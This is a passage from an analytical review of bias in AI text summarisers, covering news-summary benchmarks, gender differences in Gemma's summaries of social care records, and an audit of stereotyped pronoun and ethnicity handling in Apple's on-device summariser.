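| BART, XSum | 0.02 | 1,465 | 212 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
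| PEGASUS, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.03 | 170 | 24 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 0.01 | 662 | 153 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2 7b | 0.00 | 290 | 32 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2 13b | 0.04 | 545 | 35 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Llama-2 70b | 0.02 | 259 | 26 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

(The counts for Llama-2 7b would give 0.40 rather than the published 0.38.)

Gender made almost no difference to who appeared in the summaries. In a sample that Steen and Markert checked by hand, summaries mentioned 208 of the 688 people in the source texts, or 30%. At that rate, even the highest inclusion score, 0.04, means summaries mention about 31% of one gender and 30% of the other. Scores based on gendered words were also low, at most 0.07.

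Low scores could also mean that the test misses bias. To check, Steen and Markert asked Llama-2 13b to "put a particular focus on the women mentioned in the text". Its inclusion score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, equivalent to mentioning 42% of the women and 30% of the men. Its score based on gendered words rose from 0.07 to 0.42. Such a blatant bias is easy to detect, but the margins of error on the original scores also suggest that any subtler bias was small. For inclusion, the upper limits range from 0.03 to 0.11.

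The result may be partly due to how news is written. News reports put the main facts first, so a program can do well by summarising the opening, whoever is in it. Steen and Markert warn that gender might matter more where selection is harder, as when a program summarises many documents at once. They also worry that readers will take their result as proof that summarisers are safe.

The score also measures only whether a summary mentions a person. In the Eastbrook example, Margaret Dunn would count as included even though the summary dropped her diagnosis, and such omissions matter most in care records. The benchmark also does not test which pronoun a model picks for a nurse or surgeon of unstated gender, because the names, titles and pronouns in its articles make gender clear.

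### Invented people

All seven models invented far more men than women. They differed widely in how often they invented anyone, which the score doesn't measure. BART fine-tuned on XSum produced 1,677 invented people of identifiable gender, about one for every eight summaries. Llama-2 70b produced one for every 48 summaries.

To find the gender of an invented person, Steen and Markert looked for a Wikipedia page with exactly that name and counted its pronouns. If there was no such page, they used the first name and census data. In their hand-checked sample, a third of the people flagged as invented were actually in the source text. But only two of the 18 gender labels came from these errors, too few to explain a ratio of about nine to one.

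Many of the invented people were public figures from the time of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, Richard Nixon and the East German leader Erich Honecker. Some of these cases arose because the rewritten articles used different names. If a rewritten article calls the Soviet leader Susan Gorbachev, for example, a model may restore "Mikhail", which then counts as an invented man. In other cases, the source text gave only a surname and the model added the first name. Most of Llama-2's inventions fell into these two groups. Steen and Markert attribute the surplus of men to the news of the period, which was mostly about men.

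Whether this should count as gender bias is debatable. In an ordinary article that names Gorbachev correctly, a model has no changed name to restore, and adding "Mikhail" to a bare surname is the kind of true addition that Maynez and colleagues would accept. Steen and Markert repeated the test with new surnames as well, so that famous surnames no longer appeared with unfamiliar first names. Llama-2 13b's score fell from 0.44 to 0.32 and BART's on XSum from 0.37 to 0.29, while the other five scores changed by 0.05 or less, and some rose. The rewriting therefore does not fully explain the male surplus.

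The clash may still affect how often models invent people. In a separate experiment on race, Steen and Markert changed both first names and surnames in 612 of the articles. In that experiment, 0.5% of the people in Llama-2 70b's summaries were flagged as invented, compared with 1.2% when surnames stayed the same.

BART and PEGASUS also named the wrong authors in their summaries. The versions fine-tuned on CNN/Daily Mail credited articles from the Wall Street Journal and Xinhua to CNN contributors such as Bob Greene and David Frum, and the XSum versions credited them to BBC contributors. Many of the XSum summaries began "In our series of letters from African - American journalists", followed by a name. The phrase probably comes from a BBC series in the fine-tuning data. Steen and Markert consider these errors worse than the historical names because they are always false and credit real people,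 usually men, with articles they did not write.

BART's XSum version inserted the journalist Farai Sevenzo 352 times and George W. Bush 315 times. These two names make up 46% of its invented men, so the score of 0.37 partly reflects how often this one model repeated them.

Invented men may also help explain an earlier result that seems to conflict with this one. In *How (Un)Fair is Text Summarization?* (2023), Brown and Shokri tested summarisers on documents written by GPT-2, an early language model. Using word embeddings to measure gender bias, they found that the summaries over-represented men. Steen and Markert suggest that hallucinations are a likely cause. They also suggest that biased source texts can make a fair summariser appear biased, and that their own articles are less prone to this problem. For example, if GPT-2 tends to write about men as the main characters, a fair summariser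 will keep more men. Both explanations are plausible, but Steen and Markert did not test them by applying their measures to Brown and Shokri's documents.

### "First woman"

BART's summaries also had the highest distinguishability. Its XSum version scored 0.24, which means that 62% of its summaries were closer to other summaries about the same gender, compared with 50% expected by chance. For Llama-2, the figure was between 52% and 55%.

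Quality does not seem to explain the difference. GPT-3.5 rated summaries of the male and female versions almost equally, and the largest gap, 0.07 points for BART on XSum, was in favour of women. Steen and Markert therefore read the summaries of the articles where the two genders were easiest to tell apart.

BART's XSum version sometimes drew attention to a woman's gender when she was appointed to a powerful position. One summary describes Melissa Levin as a company's first female executive, a claim that does not appear in the article. The phrase "first woman" appeared 12 times in this model's summaries and "first female" 11 times, while "first man" appeared once and "first male" never. The other six models showed no such pattern.

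This is the same kind of error as adding "Vietnamese" to the summary about Linh Pham, and here the added detail presents a woman in charge as unusual. BBC reports often mention when a woman is the first to hold a post, so BART may well have learned the phrase in fine-tuning. But the phrase was rare, appearing in at most about one in 300 summaries of the 6,830 all-female texts. Each article has ten all-female versions, so the 23 cases may come from only a few articles.

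Distinguishability is also sensitive to ordinary differences in wording. The rewriting program does not change words like "chairman", so the benchmark contains phrases such as "Chairman Diane Sasser". Steen and Markert corrected these words by hand in 100 articles and concluded that this had no significant effect on the measures. That seems right for inclusion and hallucination, but distinguishability rose for six of the seven models. For Llama-2 70b it rose from 0.10 to 0.26, and the margins of error do not overlap. The rise probably has a harmless cause. If the article says "chairwoman", the summary may repeat the word, and replacing names and pronouns does not hide it.

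### Black and white names

The same method works for any group that names can signal. Steen and Markert replaced first names and surnames with ones that Americans associate with Black or white people, and assigned gender at random. They did not measure hallucination bias, because they did not want to build a classifier that guesses race from names.

Six of the seven models had inclusion scores of 0.04 or less. The seventh, BART fine-tuned on XSum, scored 0.17 and was more likely to mention people with Black-associated names. Its margin of error runs from 0.08 to 0.29, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Steen and Markert do not explain it. The score was highest, at 0.24, when the article's Black-associated names were female and its white-associated names were male, but the scores for other combinations were not significantly different.

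In a later test on CVs, summaries differed more often by race than by gender. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) examines language models in hiring, including six that generate text, and reports meaningful differences between summaries for different racial groups up to 20% of the time, compared with up to 3% for gender. These are maximum rates for any meaningful difference, so they are not comparable with inclusion scores. But a CV summary has to choose among one person's jobs and skills, and a test that only checks whether the person appears would miss any bias in that choice.

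### The benchmark on newer models

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) reused the benchmark in a wider comparison of eight models across nine applications, from medicine to translation. They took one male and one female version of each of the 683 articles and asked the models to summarize each version in one sentence.

| Model | Gendered words | Inclusion bias | Hallucination bias |
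|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 |
| o4-mini | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.314 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 |

Inclusion bias was again low. The highest score, 0.088 for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, would mean that summaries mentioned 32% of the people of one gender and 30% of the other. That is double the highest score among the older models, but Mekky and colleagues give no margins of error and used a tenth as many texts. Their description also suggests that everyone in a version had the same gender, in which case no summary could leave out women to make room for men, or the reverse.

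The hallucination scores are harder to interpret. Mekky and colleagues say they reused the official evaluation, in which the score depends only on the ratio of men to women among the invented people. Yet they describe it as the rate of invented names and conclude that Claude 4 struggles with hallucination. Under that formula, Claude's score of 0.500 means that every invented person with an identifiable gender was of the same gender. A model would get this score whether it invented one man in 1,366 summaries or a thousand, and without the counts we can't tell which is closer to Claude's case. Small samples easily produce extreme scores. In Steen and Markert's check on 100 articles, one version of PEGASUS also scored 0.50, though it scored 0.38 on the full set.

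This affects the ranking of the models. Mekky and colleagues score each model relative to the others on three measures and average the scores, which puts Llama 3.2 3B first for fairness in summaries and Claude 4 sixth. With an average hallucination score, Claude would have come about fourth. Summarisation has little influence on their overall ranking because they give it a third of the weight of medicine or recruitment. They reason that people who read a biased news summary can usually go back to the article.

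## Men and women in summaries of care records

A summary of a woman's social care record can leave out the most important fact about her. This could affect how much help she gets, because councils award services according to need and staff may rely on a summary to judge it. According to the London School of Economics press release *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), over half of England's local authorities use large language models to support social workers. It is unclear which models they use.

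*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested four models on real case notes. Summaries by Google's Gemma mentioned fewer health problems, and described them less directly, when the record was about a woman. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences.

### One record, two versions

The notes came from a London council's records of 3,046 older people, written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used the "pen portraits" in which social workers describe a person's needs, and kept the 2,030 with at least 200 words. Rickman then removed duplicates, portraits of more than 500 words (too long for the available hardware), and any describing a situation that would not be comparable if the person's gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

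Llama 3 prepared the remaining texts. It first copied each one, correcting the spelling and punctuation, and then rewrote the corrected copy with the other gender, so that an 87-year-old Mrs Smith with reduced mobility became an 87-year-old Mr Smith with reduced mobility. Rickman kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each, ignoring gendered words and very common ones. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The average age was 82.

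BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, and Llama 3 and the first Gemma, both from 2024, summarised every version. Each model wrote six summaries of each version, five with length limits (from 50 to 300 words or word pieces) and one without. That makes 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. The LSE press release mistakenly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.

### Counterfactual fairness

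Rickman's standard is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. Let $A$ be a person's gender, $X$ everything else known about them and $\hat Y$ the model's output. The model is fair to a person of gender $a$ if, for any other gender $a'$ and every possible output $y$,

$$P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}=y\mid A=a,X=x)=P(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}=y\mid A=a,X=x).$$

The left side is the probability of an output for the person as they are, and the right side is its probability with only their gender changed. A model breaks the rule if some summaries are more likely for one gender than for the other. Two summaries of the same record can still differ by chance.

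The definition suits outputs that are easy to compare, such as insurance premiums. Summaries almost always differ in some way, so Rickman compared their sentiment, how often they mentioned certain themes, and how often they used individual words. A model could pass all three comparisons and still be unfair by the definition.

Swapping gendered words is also not quite the same as changing a person's gender. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors* that the definition relies on a causal model. If Mrs Smith had been born a man, she might have had a different job and different illnesses, and her social worker might have written about her differently. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" tests only whether the summariser reacts to the word, but that is enough for judging a summariser.

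### Sentiment

Sentiment classifiers score how positive or negative a text is. Rickman considered three and first tested them on the source texts, whose male and female versions state the same facts and should get the same score. In the appendix to a working paper from March 2025, Rickman reports that one classifier, based on a model called DistilBERT, scored the male versions 0.007 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was tiny but very consistent, so Rickman discarded that classifier.

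DistilBERT's gap on the source texts, 0.007, was the same size as the gap Rickman later measured in Gemma's summaries with another classifier, Regard. If Rickman had kept DistilBERT, a perfectly fair summariser could have looked about as biased as Gemma. Regard's gap on the source texts was less than 0.001 and not significant.

The table shows the average score for summaries about women minus the average for men. An asterisk marks the gaps that were significant at the 5% level.

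| Model | Regard | SiEBERT |
|---|---|---|
| BART | −0.0036 | 0.0094* |
| T5 | −0.0049* | −0.0100* |
| Gemma | 0.0069* | 0.0420* |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | −0.0055 |

SiEBERT labels each sentence positive or negative, so a gap of 0.042 means about four more positive sentences per hundred for women. When Rickman repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, Gemma's gaps were always significant, Llama 3's never were, and the results for BART and T5 depended on the method.

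A care summary can score as more positive because it mentions less illness, and someone who sounds well may get less help. The scores for Gemma's summaries therefore don't by themselves establish a bias in favour of women. The scores from the two classifiers, Regard and SiEBERT, also had a correlation of only 0.09, and as summaries got longer, Regard rated them more positive and SiEBERT more negative. Neither classifier was trained on care records. The scores are good evidence that Gemma treated the two versions differently, but Rickman needed the other comparisons to find out how.

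### What Gemma left out

To compare themes, Rickman used Llama 3 and Gemma to find relevant words in the source texts, then edited the lists by hand. The "subjective language" theme covers words such as "dirty", "excessive" and "rude". The listed words appeared equally often in the male and female source texts.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
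| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms, 8% more mental-health terms and 10% more appearance terms for men than for women. The effect on a typical summary is small. Across 3,702 summaries about each gender, Gemma used an average of 4.1 physical-health terms per summary for men and 3.9 for women. The significance test treats each word as independent, but the six summaries of a record are likely to repeat much of the same material. The result is therefore less certain than its p-value of under 0.001 suggests.

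The differences in single words are larger. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times against 105, and "disabled" 18 times against once. Words that were more common for women include "despite" (753 against 478) and "needs" (3,656 against 3,209). These three pairs show how the wording could change the impression a summary gives:

| Summary of the male version | Summary of the female version |
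|---|---|
| "was treated for delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| "is unable to receive chemotherapy" | "Chemotherapy is not recommended" |

The first pair shows bias by omission, because someone who reads only the woman's summary can't tell what was wrong with her. Rickman describes the language Gemma used for women as euphemistic. The other two pairs are examples of this, although the summaries in each pair differ in substance as well as tone. In the second pair, the man seems to need help at home and the woman doesn't. In the third, the man cannot have a treatment, while the woman's doctors might only have advised against it.

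Not every difference makes a woman's needs sound smaller. In another pair, the woman is "a wheelchair user", which is more informative than "a disabled individual", the phrase used for the man. Gemma also used "able" more often for men (848 times against 689 for women), so it seems to have described more directly what men could do as well as what they couldn't.

The biggest difference in wording was in the word "text", which appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Gemma more often opened a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes", and tended to begin a man's with the man himself. This may have caused some of the omissions, since such an opening uses up part of a short summary. If so, the gap between women and men should be widest under the tightest length limits. Rickman tested whether the gender gap in sentiment varied with the limit, across all four models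 together, and found no significant evidence that it did.

"Disabled" is the most striking of Gemma's words but probably the weakest evidence. BART showed the reverse pattern, using it 18 times for women and never for men. BART's counts for "land" were the same, which is hard to explain as a stereotype. Each record was summarised six times, so a phrase from just three records can produce 18 uses. The results for "unable" and "complex" are more reliable because those words appear much more often.

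BART's and T5's summaries of the male and female versions of a record more often differed in which facts they included. In one case, BART's two summaries matched except that the woman's ended with an extra sentence: "Ms Smith continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs." BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. The difference is not statistically significant, but Rickman argues that even one such sentence could affect how a social worker treats someone.

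Cho (2026) mixes up some of these results in a later review, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, writing that Gemma softened women's cognitive decline and fracture risk into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety". Rickman reports no such pattern for Gemma. BART used "emotional" more for women, 33 times against 6 for men, but used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

### Were the men's illnesses invented?

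Gemma could have mentioned more illness in men because it left out women's diagnoses or because it invented some for men. To find out, Rickman searched every summary for 54 medical terms and checked whether each term it contained was also in the source text. Across 29,616 summaries, the four models had about 1.6 million chances to invent a diagnosis and did so 18 times, 11 for women and 7 for men.

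The figure of 1.6 million makes the models sound more accurate than they were, since few summaries were likely to mention most of the 54 terms. It is more useful to compare the 18 inventions with the 674 extra physical-health terms in Gemma's summaries of men. Even if Gemma had made all 18, and all were about men, they would explain very few of the extra terms.

However, the check covers only diagnoses. It would not catch Gemma calling a man's history "complex" when the social worker had not, or describing a woman as independent when the record did not support it. Some of the differences in wording may therefore be hallucinations too.

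The news summaries that Steen and Markert tested had almost the opposite problem, with little bias in who was included but many more invented men than invented women. The difference is partly due to what the researchers measured. A care record has one main subject, who will appear in almost any summary of it, so a test that only counted people would have found no bias in Gemma's summaries.

### How reliable are the comparisons?

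Llama 3 got the best results, but it had also been used to exchange the genders in the source texts. This may have helped it, because the texts were already in a form it had produced, and Rickman had discarded pairs in which its rewriting changed the length of a sentence. All four models received the same texts, so this doesn't explain why Gemma did badly. A stricter test would use a different program to exchange the genders, as Steen and Markert did. Rickman also repeated the analysis on about 400 artificial case notes written by language models and again found significant differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3.

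The sentences in any one of Rickman's pairs could differ by chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical AI system ten times on each of 16 invented cases and compared its decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Two runs on the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time, and for five other models the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A whole summary can vary in many more ways than a yes-or-no decision. The totals are more trustworthy because, over hundreds of records, chance differences should favour men about as often as women.

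Rickman did not measure any care decisions, but argues that a manager who reads about a man's "complex medical history" and a woman "living alone in a town house" may think the man needs help more urgently. An assessment in person might correct this, though Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect it to do so completely. An experiment could test whether the wording affects decisions by giving social workers one version of each summary and asking how much care the person should receive.

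The source texts were also much shorter than full care records, which can span decades. Rickman sees no compelling reason to expect longer texts to produce more gendered language. That may be right about wording, but a summary of a long record has to leave out far more, so a model has more chances to omit different things for men and women.

Rickman cites two other studies for context, but neither is much help. Rickman says that Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, also found Llama 3 fairer than Gemma. However, they tested Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 rather than the first version, and their fairness test compared how models continued a piece of text when its pronouns changed. As contrary evidence, Rickman cites Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, for higher gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of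 Wikipedia content. That paper is no evidence against Llama 3, because it came out before Llama 3 existed and rates the quality of news summaries rather than gender bias. Rickman may have meant a different study.

### Newer models

Google said its teams would examine the findings, according to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*. The company also pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already available. This is a fair objection to applying the figures to current models, but it doesn't show that the later versions are less biased.

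Tests of newer models on medical cases have mostly looked at decisions rather than summaries. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini cases in which men and women had identical neurological symptoms. All three model families treated the women's cases as less urgent. The largest effect, a Cohen's $h$ of over 2.2, is equivalent to sending 90% of men and 2% of women to emergency care. The models apparently attributed the women's symptoms to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mostly affects younger women. The condition can cause permanent loss of sight, so it also needs urgent attention. The gap disappeared at age 65, which suggests that this mistake would be rare among people as old as those in Rickman's records.

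Other audits count how often a decision changes when the patient's gender does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites rates between 9.9% and 43.8% for five commercial models in emergency triage. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models change their decisions when the gender stays the same. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of admitting a man and a 30% chance of admitting a woman with the same symptoms. Its decisions on the two versions will differ 46% of the time, by the formula Bellibatlu and colleagues give. If the chance were 35% for both, the decisions would still differ 45.5% of the time. A serious bias can therefore barely change this rate, which can be high even without bias.

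Studies of newer clinical summaries give some reason to keep checking for omissions. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital in 2025 without knowing which ones a doctor had written. They rated the AI summaries about as correct as the doctors' but less complete, with a median score of 4.5 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 5 for the doctors'. These ratings cannot show whether the missing details differed between men and women. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which examined 100 hospital visits, says that developers still need to test such tools for racial and gender bias before hospitals use them.

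## Occupations and ethnicity in Apple's message summaries

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, automatically summarises notifications, texts and emails, so users may see a summary before they read the message. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, tested the model behind these features for several kinds of bias.

Apple (2025) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters, compressed to 2 bits each, that runs on the device. Developers can use it in their own apps through the Foundation Models framework. AI Forensics built an app that used this framework to send texts to the model and collected the summaries. The table combines its published results with the fuller account in The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

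| Test | Source texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pronouns | Over 70,000 scenarios about two people with different jobs | 77% of summaries picked one person, and 67% of those picks fitted a gender stereotype |
| Ethnicity | 200 invented news stories in four versions each | Summaries kept the ethnicity of 53% of white, 64% of Black, 86% of Hispanic and 89% of Asian people |
| First names | 200 BBC headlines | Summaries kept the first names of 80% of women and 69% of men |
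| Other social groups | 900 ambiguous scenarios | 15% of summaries invented a link, and 72% of those links fitted a stereotype |

The Decoder reports a total of more than 10,000 summaries, which is far too low. Even with one summary per scenario, the pronoun test would have produced 70,000. The ethnicity test adds 8,000, because the model summarised each version ten times, and the other two tests add at least 1,100. The Decoder's figure may leave out the pronoun test, since the other three tests total at least 9,100.

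### Guessing who "she" is

The pronoun test uses messages like this invented one: "The surgeon rang the nurse because she was running late." Either person could have been late, so the summary "Nurse running late, surgeon rang" is a hallucination. "Surgeon rang nurse about running late" is nearly as short and leaves open who was late.

About 52% of all summaries contained a stereotyped guess about the pronoun (0.77 × 0.67), 25% contained a guess that went against the stereotype, and 23% left the pronoun ambiguous.

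Only part of the 52% is due to gender. If every scenario pairs a typically male job with a typically female one, and "he" and "she" appear equally often, a program that guessed at random would fit the stereotype half the time. If it also guessed in 77% of summaries, 38.5% of summaries would fit the stereotype and 38.5% would go against it. By that comparison, gender changed the answer in about 13% of summaries. The other guesses are still errors, but a model could make them without gender bias, for instance by always choosing the person named first.

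Before this audit, researchers had found associations between gender and work in many kinds of text and models. In some word embeddings, "man" is closer to "programmer" than "woman" is. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) lists the words that best predicted a person's gender in a set of biographies. They include "nurse", "husband" and "children" for women, and "chief", "software" and, in biographies of nurses, "president" for men. Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, found large differences between descriptions of men and women in celebrity news and in student reviews of computer science professors, though the differences were not the same in both. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) reports that stories written by language models stressed warmth in women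 and competence in men.

### The tests from 2018

The pronoun test closely resembles two earlier tests of coreference. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Winogender schemas, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations. Each sentence mentions one person by their job and a second person, and uses a pronoun for one of them. In "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she was already dead", the pronoun must refer to the passenger. If the ending is "even though she knew it was too late", it must refer to the paramedic. Changing "she" to "he" should not change the answer. Human readers chose the intended answer 94.9% of the time.

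Rudinger and colleagues tested three coreference systems on pairs of sentences that differed only in the gender of the pronoun. The system that used handwritten rules changed its answer in 68% of the pairs, the statistical system in 28% and the neural network in 13%. All three were also more likely to link a male pronoun than a female one to the person with the job.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) published a similar test, WinoBias, the same month. It has 3,160 sentences built from 40 occupations, and each sentence names two people by their jobs, as AI Forensics' scenarios do. Its three systems scored an average of 21.1 points higher when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it did not. (The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed links and false ones.)

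Zhao and colleagues traced part of the gap to OntoNotes, the text collection the systems had learned from, which Steen and Markert later rewrote for their benchmark. Over 80% of the people it refers to with gendered pronouns are male, and references to men are more than twice as likely as references to women to include a job title. The researchers added a copy of the training text with the genders swapped, hid people's names and used word embeddings with less gender bias. The neural system's gap fell from 26.6 points to 1.1 on the sentences that require knowledge of the world to understand, while its score on ordinary text fell only from 67.7 to 66.3.

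Because these sentences have a right answer, a tester can compare a system's accuracy when that answer fits a stereotype and when it doesn't. AI Forensics' scenarios have no right answer, and a summariser should leave it unclear whom the pronoun refers to. A tester therefore needs to measure how often the system guesses and, separately, whether its guesses tend to follow stereotypes. *WinoPron* (2024), a later test based on Winogender, similarly separates errors caused by biased associations from errors by systems that cannot do the task.

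### Do real workforce shares excuse the guess?

The guesses by Apple's model almost perfectly match the share of women in American occupations, according to The Decoder. AppleInsider suggests that the model is just using what it learned in training. That may be right, and it might make the guesses seem reasonable.

A worked example shows how good such guesses could be. In the employment figures that Zhao and colleagues used, women were 90% of nurses and 38% of physicians. Suppose that a message mentions one of each, and that the pronoun is equally likely to refer to either. If the pronoun is "she", the probability that it means the nurse is

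$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.38}=0.70.$$

With "she", a program that always chose the nurse would be wrong in 30% of these messages. That is better than tossing a coin, but every error would attribute a female physician's actions to the nurse. With "he", always choosing the physician would be wrong 14% of the time, and those errors would all affect male nurses. The reader would have no sign that the summary contained a guess. Workforce shares might justify the guess if the program had to make one, but it can keep the sentence ambiguous.

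A close match on a graph also doesn't mean that a model reproduces the true proportions. In an example from Rudinger and colleagues, 38.5% of managers in the United States were women, but only 5.18% of mentions of managers were female in a large collection of web news that many coreference systems relied on. The three systems linked no managers to female pronouns. A system makes an all-or-nothing choice about each pronoun, so a modest imbalance in the data can become a total one in its answers. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found a similar exaggeration when it had four newer models invent people in 41 occupations. In nearly every occupation, the invented workers were more uniform in gender than the real ones.

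Apple's model did not stereotype as strongly as the systems in the manager example, since a third of its guesses went against the stereotype. In any case, Apple designed the model to support 15 languages, and American figures may be a poor guide to messages from other countries.

### Whose ethnicity stays in the summary

For its counterfactual test of ethnicity, AI Forensics wrote four versions of each news story, in which the main character was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. In one example, the summary kept "Hispanic" before "man" but dropped "white" from the matching version. This is inclusion bias rather than invention, because the labels were all in the source text, unlike "Vietnamese" in the Eastbrook example.

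The gap is very large. Steen and Markert's inclusion score is 6.2 for Asian people compared with white people, while their highest score for whether summaries mentioned men or women was 0.04. Omitting an adjective is a much smaller change than omitting a person, so more variation is to be expected, but hardly this much. The ten summaries of each version probably repeat one another, so the evidence is closer to 200 independent stories than to 8,000 summaries, but that is still plenty to establish a gap of 36 percentage points.

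The model repeated a person's ethnicity less often when the person was white. It may have learned this from journalists and other writers, who often mention ethnicity only when a person isn't white. AppleInsider interprets the result to mean that the model assumes people are white most of the time, but the test can't show this because every story stated the person's ethnicity.

If so, the model adds a second imbalance to the one already in people's messages. Suppose that writers mention ethnicity for 10% of white people and 30% of Asian people. At the audit's rates, the summaries would mention it for about 5% and 27%, so a threefold difference would become a fivefold one. This matters most in reports of crime, where repeatedly mentioning some ethnicities and not others can give readers a false idea of who commits it. An editor could reasonably keep ethnicity in every summary or in none, but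 the choice should not depend on the ethnicity.

The test of first names gave weaker evidence. Summaries more often referred to men by surname alone, which research has linked to higher perceived status, according to The Decoder. But the test used 200 real headlines, and the men and women in them may have differed in fame or occupation. A president, for example, is easier to identify by surname alone than a local teacher. The sample is also small. If half the headlines were about women and the model summarised each headline once, a gap of 11 points or more would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Swapping the genders in the headlines would give clearer evidence.

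### Invented links in other scenarios

The remaining 900 scenarios covered eight social dimensions, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. One mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and a positive test result that could have belonged to either. The summary attributed the result to the gay client. In another, one of two panellists did not know the topic, and the summary said it was the panellist with short stature. Other summaries linked a Syrian student to terrorism and described a pregnant job applicant as unfit for work.

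The model invented links much less often here than in the pronoun test (15% of the time compared with 77%), possibly because "one of the clients" clearly leaves the person unidentified, whereas "she" normally refers to someone the reader can identify. Many people would also guess who "she" was without noticing the ambiguity. It would be useful to know how often human summarisers do this.

AI Forensics gave the same scenarios to Google's Gemma3-1B, which has a third as many parameters as Apple's model. Gemma invented a link in 6% of summaries, and 59% of those links fitted a stereotype. Stereotyped links therefore appeared in 3.5% of all its summaries, compared with 10.8% for Apple's model. If each scenario was summarised once, Gemma would have invented only about 54 links, too few to distinguish 59% from an even split. The 72% for Apple's model is based on about 135 links and is much harder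 to attribute to chance.

AI Forensics takes Gemma's lower rate as evidence that such errors are avoidable in summarisation, even for a small model. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show why Gemma made fewer. It may have copied more of the original wording, which would have preserved the ambiguity. The first generation of Gemma did worst in Rickman's test on care records, so we can't judge a model's fairness by its brand name.

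### From the test to the phone

AI Forensics acknowledges that it wrote its scenarios to probe particular biases, and that real notifications may be worded differently and may not contain the same ambiguous pronouns. AppleInsider considers the last point the biggest flaw in the research. The WinoBias results give this objection some support. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes texts, the neural system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Gender had little effect when the text contained enough other clues. The 77% and 67% are therefore rates for hard cases, not for messages in general.

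Rare errors can still add up across hundreds of millions of devices. If 100 million people received ten summaries a day, and one message in 10,000 contained an ambiguous pronoun, the audit's rates would imply about 52,000 stereotyped guesses a day. These numbers are only illustrative, and a better estimate would require a sample of real messages.

It is also uncertain how closely the app reproduced Apple's own feature. Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* warns that evaluators may test a full-precision model while users get a heavily compressed one. AI Forensics avoided that problem because the framework uses the model on the device. But Apple has described fine-tuning its models for particular tasks, including summarising notifications, whereas the framework gives developers the general model. The audit is therefore better evidence about other companies' apps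 that use the framework than about the summaries on the lock screen.

Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reported a reply from Apple. The company had already turned off summaries for news apps after the BBC complained about false ones, including a notification that Luigi Mangione, who was awaiting trial for murder, had shot himself. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that news summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26. A separate study of Apple's larger server model, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), found no sign that applicants' names affected the model's assessments of their CVs, though it warns against concluding that the model is free of bias.

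Apple has since announced AFM 3 Core, a successor to the model that AI Forensics tested. Human graders preferred the new model on 45.6% of prompts and the old one on 23.3%. Apple says it works to avoid perpetuating stereotypes, but its announcement includes no measurements of bias. Repeating the audit on AFM 3 Core would show whether it also makes fewer of these errors.

### The argument from the EU AI Act

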